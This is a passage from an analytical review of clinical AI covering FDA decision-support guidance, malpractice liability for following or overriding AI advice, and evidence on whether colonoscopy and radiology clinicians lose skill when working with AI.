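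Under the first condition, software that reads mammograms or retinal photographs is always a device, however modest its role. A program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from written notes may not be a device, but it is one if it gives the same suggestions directly to patients.

For independent review, the FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the studies that tested it, so that they can judge whether the method suits their patients. It also recommends that the output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values for the patient. This basic form of uncertainty reporting would tell a doctor that the potassium level was missing, but not necessarily how much the missing value might change the risk estimate.

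The FDA also considers that software for critical, urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its recommendations. The agency plans to enforce device rules for a program that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, but not for one that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary records.

The guidance is looser than the 2022 version in some respects. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* notes that the FDA now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Previously, the safest design was a list of options. A single answer is quicker to read, but it removes the alternatives that might have made a doctor hesitate. The software also has to determine that the alternatives are very unlikely, which requires good calibration.

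The fourth condition fits a simple risk formula better than a language model. A doctor can see that age and blood pressure raised the risk a formula calculated. A language model can write a convincing justification for its diagnosis, but the justification is more output from the same model and may not reflect how it reached that diagnosis. The condition also concerns what the maker intends the software to allow, and it does not require evidence that clinicians review the reasons or detect errors when they do.

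The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that asks for comments but proposes no change in policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the discussion paper rates a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, and expects more evidence as both increase. Under this approach, the same language model could face light requirements when it summarises a guideline and strict ones when it changes a dose by itself.

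### Who is liable for following or overriding advice

Liability depends on the country and the facts, but in most malpractice cases the central question is whether the clinician acted with reasonable professional care. The AI's recommendation is one piece of evidence about that. Following it does not excuse a clinician if a careful colleague would have questioned it, and overriding it is not in itself negligent.

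| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | Usually no claim | Clinician may be liable if the error was recognisable; the maker may be liable if the product was defective |
| Clinician overrode it | Clinician may be liable if the decision fell below accepted practice | Usually no claim |

A hospital can also be liable, either as the clinician's employer or for choosing, installing or monitoring the software badly. When a faulty threshold affects every patient, it is hard to blame the doctor who saw one patient's result.

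Courts compare clinicians with accepted practice, so doctors are often legally safest doing what their colleagues usually do. If an AI recommends an unusual treatment, a doctor who gives the usual one instead has a legal defence even if the AI was right, but a doctor who follows the AI lacks that defence if the patient is harmed. This encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already intended to do, so they lose the benefit of its advice in the cases where it would add something. That incentive could weaken if using AI itself becomes accepted practice.

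Stored warnings create the opposite pressure, to recall more patients. If a radiologist dismisses a spot that software marked on an X-ray and it proves to be cancer, a court may later review the record with that knowledge. Radiologists in the MASAI trial often overrode the software's strongest warnings. If each of those decisions carried a legal risk, some radiologists would recall more healthy women to protect themselves. Briefly noting the reason for an override would help a court judge the decision by what the radiologist could see at the time.

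Claims against manufacturers will become easier in the European Union. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless, and a court can presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. It may still be hard to say what counts as a defect in a product that people expect to be wrong sometimes. For example, a retinal test with a sensitivity of 87% misses 13% of patients with the disease even when it works as its maker promised.

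## Whether clinicians lose skill when they work with AI

Nearly every arrangement described so far depends on a clinician who can overrule the software, or take over when it abstains or breaks down. If working with AI weakens that ability, a hospital could get better results while the software is running but worse ones whenever it is off. The direct evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where doctors have a standard measure of how well they search. This measure, the adenoma detection rate, is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

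### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and learning the machine's errors

To measure deskilling, researchers have to test the same clinicians without AI before and after a period of using it. They also need a comparison group that worked without AI throughout, because clinicians' skills and the patients they see also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

A trainee may instead never acquire the skill. A before-and-after comparison cannot show this, because trainees start with little skill and usually improve. A trainee whose detection rate rises from 15% to 25% might have reached 30% without AI. A useful study would compare trainees taught with AI to similar trainees taught without it, testing both groups without AI at the same stage.

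Clinicians may also learn the machine's errors. If the software never marks a certain kind of flat growth, clinicians who work with it may start to see such growths as normal. Suppose a test contains 90 lesions that the software recognises and ten that it misses. Before working with the software, a clinician finds 70 of the 90 and six of the ten. Afterwards, the clinician finds 73 of the 90 and three of the ten. The total is 76 both times, but the clinician now misses seven of the ten lesions that the software misses, up from four. To detect this, a test must include enough cases that the software gets wrong, and clinicians who have never used the software must take the same test.

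Clinicians' performance with AI cannot show any of these effects, because the software may make up for skills they lack. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025) found that trainees using AI at an Austrian hospital detected adenomas in 42.9% of colonoscopies, and experts using AI in 39.8%. In earlier years, trainees without AI had detected them in 21.5%. Trainees who reach 42.9% with AI might detect adenomas in 20% of colonoscopies on their own, or in 40%. Bernhofer and colleagues suggest that AI might allow early training without constant direct supervision, but a hospital should first check what its trainees can find with the software off.

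### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some from the three months before the software was introduced and the rest from AI-free days in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software was introduced. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

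| | Before AI | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89). The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the patients may have changed as well as the endoscopists.

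Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. This freed appointments for people waiting for diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose from 795 to 1,382. If the 587 additional patients had fewer adenomas than the usual patients, the detection rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. The rate among the additional patients would have to be about 14%, half the usual rate, to explain the whole fall. The study found roughly that rate among patients under 60, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59, so the waiting list probably does not explain the whole fall. A rate of 21% among the additional patients would still explain half of it.

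Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the centres recorded, and they had not recorded the reason for the colonoscopy for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones. The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remain. She also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who had the AI off were chosen at random. The study had no withdrawal times (how long the endoscopist inspects the bowel while pulling the instrument out), which would show whether the endoscopists had begun to hurry.

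The rate with AI on, 25.3%, was also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier trial of the same software had found a relative increase in detection of about 20%. If the patients had not changed, the endoscopists must have lost more skill within a few months than the software could make up for. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, a 20% increase on an unaided rate of about 21% would give about 25%. Both explanations fit the figures, but the second doesn't require experts to lose skill so quickly.

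The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a smaller drop that could be chance. About two-thirds of the overall fall therefore came from five people, whose high starting rate may have been partly luck. A different group of 19 endoscopists could easily have produced a different result. In correspondence published under the study's title by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, members of the Polish team called their work hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

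### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, with a target of at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven were trainees with between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger.

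| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Trainees | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

AI clearly helped the trainees while it was on. Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first and last phases, and Pedersen and colleagues observed neither learning nor deskilling.

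The trainees' result is weaker than it looks in the table. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. Their combined rate fell from 24.7% to 17.9%, but the second figure is based on only ten patients with polyps. The combined rate for the other four rose from 37.5% to 38.8%. The group's average rose mainly because these four, who had found more polyps from the start, did nearly 90% of the procedures in the last phase. The odds ratio is close to 1 because it adjusts for such differences between endoscopists.

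The comparison does not adjust for differences between patients. The median age of the trainees' patients rose from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists find fewer polyps, fell from 26% to 15%. Both changes make endoscopists more likely to find polyps. By a rough calculation, the age difference alone could raise an odds ratio of 0.87 to the observed 1.03, so the result may mask a modest loss of skill. Trainees would also normally improve over the roughly 17 months between the two phases, so an unchanged detection rate could mean that AI slowed their learning. The trial could not test this because it had no comparison group of trainees without AI.

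Results for individual endoscopists are weak evidence of whether they lost skill. Three of the experienced endoscopists found fewer polyps in the last phase than in the first, and three found more. For someone with 100 procedures in each phase, chance alone can move the detection rate by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

### Whether the two studies conflict

One review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, overstates the difference between the colonoscopy studies by calling them inconsistent. The odds ratio was 0.93 for experienced endoscopists in Norway (interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 0.69 in Poland (0.53 to 0.89), so the intervals overlap. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the Norwegian data do not exclude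 a decline nearly as large as the Polish one.

The outcomes also differ. The Polish rate counts adenomas of any size, confirmed under the microscope. The Norwegian rate leaves out everything below 5 mm but includes other types of polyp. If endoscopists who are used to AI mainly miss tiny adenomas, the Polish rate would fall and the Norwegian one would hardly change. The Polish data fit this idea, because the number of advanced adenomas (the large or more abnormal ones most closely linked to later cancer) stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. However, with so few advanced adenomas, the study could have missed a substantial change.

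Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps the effect wears off after doctors stop using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated without it. If they are right, doctors could recover much faster than if they had lost the ability to recognise polyps.

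The most important difference may be that AI did not measurably help the experienced Norwegians, whose detection rate was slightly lower with it than before. Perhaps they already noticed nearly everything it marked, or paid little attention to it. Either way, they had no reason to depend on the software, so the trial is a weak test of what happens to experts who come to depend on it.

A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues summarise, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, and that endoscopists with high detection rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* rightly calls this reassuring, but three years of practice and other improvements could hide a harmful effect of AI.

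Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. In such a trial, half of the endoscopists would start with AI and half without it, then swap. A change in the patients, such as the one in Poland, would affect both halves equally. Every endoscopist would also need to do some procedures without AI in each period, with enough time between periods for any effect of AI to wear off.

### Trainees who learned with AI

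*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six young endoscopists from one Polish centre. Three had trained with AI and three without it, and each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The comparison covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did independently, all without AI.

Trainees who had learned with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for those who had learned without it. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%). The study appropriately compares unaided skill at the same career stage, and its result is the opposite of what we would expect if AI prevented learning. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. However, the AI-trained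 group took about a minute longer to withdraw the instrument, though the time was missing for 38% of procedures.

The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, makes the result look more certain than it is. The calculation treats the study as a comparison of 6,000 patients, but the question is about endoscopists, and each group had only three. The seven Norwegian trainees had rates between 22% and 46% before they used AI, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points for reasons unrelated to training. Even a complete split, with all three endoscopists in one group outperforming all three in the other, would occur by chance one time in ten. The trainees also had different mentors and were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training.

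Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority for AI because trainees benefit most while using it. The recommendation is reasonable for today's patients, but the best evidence that it is also good for the trainees' later skill is this comparison of six people.

### Radiology, pathology and language models

Outside colonoscopy, most of the evidence is indirect. Sánchez's search covered image readers and language models, and included studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI. His review relies on only one such study, the Polish one, but his selective search may have missed others. He treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirmation.

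In the MASAI breast screening trial, the same radiologists read mammograms with and without AI, much as the Polish endoscopists performed colonoscopies with and without it. Late in the trial, the radiologists found fewer cancers without AI, which could be due to deskilling or chance.

Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. This shows that expecting help can reduce attention before any skill has had time to fade. In colonoscopy, an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors then wait for the software's marks and stop searching systematically, and that trainees may never develop a good search pattern. The eye-tracking study does not show whether the narrower search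 continues when the AI is off.

For language models, Zhou mentions a 2025 preprint in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had less brain activity than those who wrote without AI. The study didn't involve clinical work, and lower brain activity during a task doesn't show a loss of skill. A better study would have junior doctors diagnose patients with or without a language model for a year, then test both groups without it.

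Researchers could measure skill loss more easily in radiology and pathology than in colonoscopy. A radiologist can read the same stored images before and after a year of working with AI, provided that enough time has passed to forget them. Changes in the mix of patients, the main weakness of the Polish study, would then not affect the comparison.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer practise the whole task in every case and learn where they and the software disagree. Trials of this approach measured diagnoses made with AI, so they do not show whether the approach preserves unaided skill.

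The method has few drawbacks for patients beyond slightly longer waits when the clinician reads a still image or a written case. It could fail if clinicians treat the first answer as a formality because they know a second opinion is coming. It is impractical in colonoscopy because the software marks polyps on live video. The endoscopist would have to inspect each part of the bowel twice, which would lengthen an uncomfortable procedure.

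### Regular work without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend deliberate practice with the AI off, during routine work or on a simulator. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions of this kind for trainees. The Polish study gives a reason for caution about this approach. After AI was introduced, endoscopists there still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If their skill declined, even this much practice did not prevent it. No group used AI for every procedure, so the study cannot show whether working without AI some of the time reduced any loss.

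Patients treated on those days don't get the software's help. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% and reduced the share of missed adenomas by 55%. A department that finds adenomas in 30% of patients without AI and 36% with it would find them in about six fewer people per 1,000 examined if it turned the software off for one patient in ten.

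Most of those adenomas would be tiny. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two trials in people whose stool test had found blood, a group at higher risk. AI increased the detection of small adenomas but not of advanced ones. In the meta-analysis, doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Occasional AI-free days in colonoscopy would therefore probably do little harm.

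If radiologists read some screening mammograms without AI to maintain their skills, they could miss more cancers, since radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI support. Practicing on stored mammograms would avoid this risk.

If using AI weakens endoscopists' unaided work, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, trials in which the same endoscopists work both with and without it will overstate what the software adds to a department that has never had it. Those trials would still correctly measure what patients lose on a day without AI, because the endoscopists that day are used to having it. At the Polish centres, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, a loss of about three percentage points.

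### Test cases with known answers

A hospital can also test its clinicians on stored cases with known diagnoses. This is the most practical way to find out whether they have learned the software's errors, because the hospital can include cases that the software got wrong. Clinicians can also learn from the test if they see the correct answers afterwards. The colonoscopy studies did not try this, so they offer no evidence that it prevents deskilling.

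Such tests put no patient at risk, and reading 100 mammograms at a minute each takes less than two hours. But a single test gives only a rough estimate. If 50 of the images show cancer and a radiologist finds 40, the radiologist's true sensitivity could be from about 67% to 89%, so the hospital would need to combine results from several radiologists or years. In colonoscopy, video clips can test whether a doctor recognises a polyp, but not whether the doctor steers the instrument well enough to bring it into view.

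People also tend to concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. If working with AI mainly reduces everyday attention, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, clinicians could do well on the test and still miss more in ordinary work. Mixing unannounced test images into the normal worklist would help, as long as the system keeps them out of real patients' records.

### Monitoring of unaided performance

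Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately. Zhou's unit at Stanford, which does not currently use AI for colonoscopy, tracks each endoscopist's detection rates and withdrawal times and works with those whose detection rates are low. A unit that uses AI could do the same for procedures done without it.

Monitoring doesn't prevent skill loss by itself, and it is slow to detect a decline in one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each before and 34 after. A large department could reach 800 by combining its doctors' results, but then it wouldn't know whose skill had declined. Monitoring also requires some procedures to be done without AI, so it has the same disadvantage for patients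 as regular AI-free work.

### Skills that may safely lapse

Not every skill is worth what it takes to preserve it. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), in Newsweek, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says surgeons can now deal with many of those complications without opening it. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly write of "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who spends less effort spotting polyps could spend more exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter.

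Chehade's example is one surgeon's recollection of a skill that became less necessary because the technology improved. Whether the same is true of a diagnostic skill depends on what happens when the AI is absent or wrong. If the software fails visibly, the hospital can postpone examinations that aren't urgent. But if the software overlooks a lesion, nothing shows that it has failed, and only a clinician who can still recognise the lesion will find it.

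In colonoscopy, doctors could plausibly let their skill at spotting small, ordinary adenomas lapse, because the software finds them well and few are dangerous. They still need to recognise sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous, because AI made no significant difference to how often doctors found or missed them in the meta-analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite.

Clinicians have even more reason to keep their skills when an AI defers harder cases to them, because they may find those cases hard to learn without practice on easier ones. In Tanner's article, Eric Poon of Duke Health asks what hospitals owe clinicians in training. An experienced doctor who lets a skill lapse may be able to recover it, but a trainee who never learned it would have to start from the beginning.
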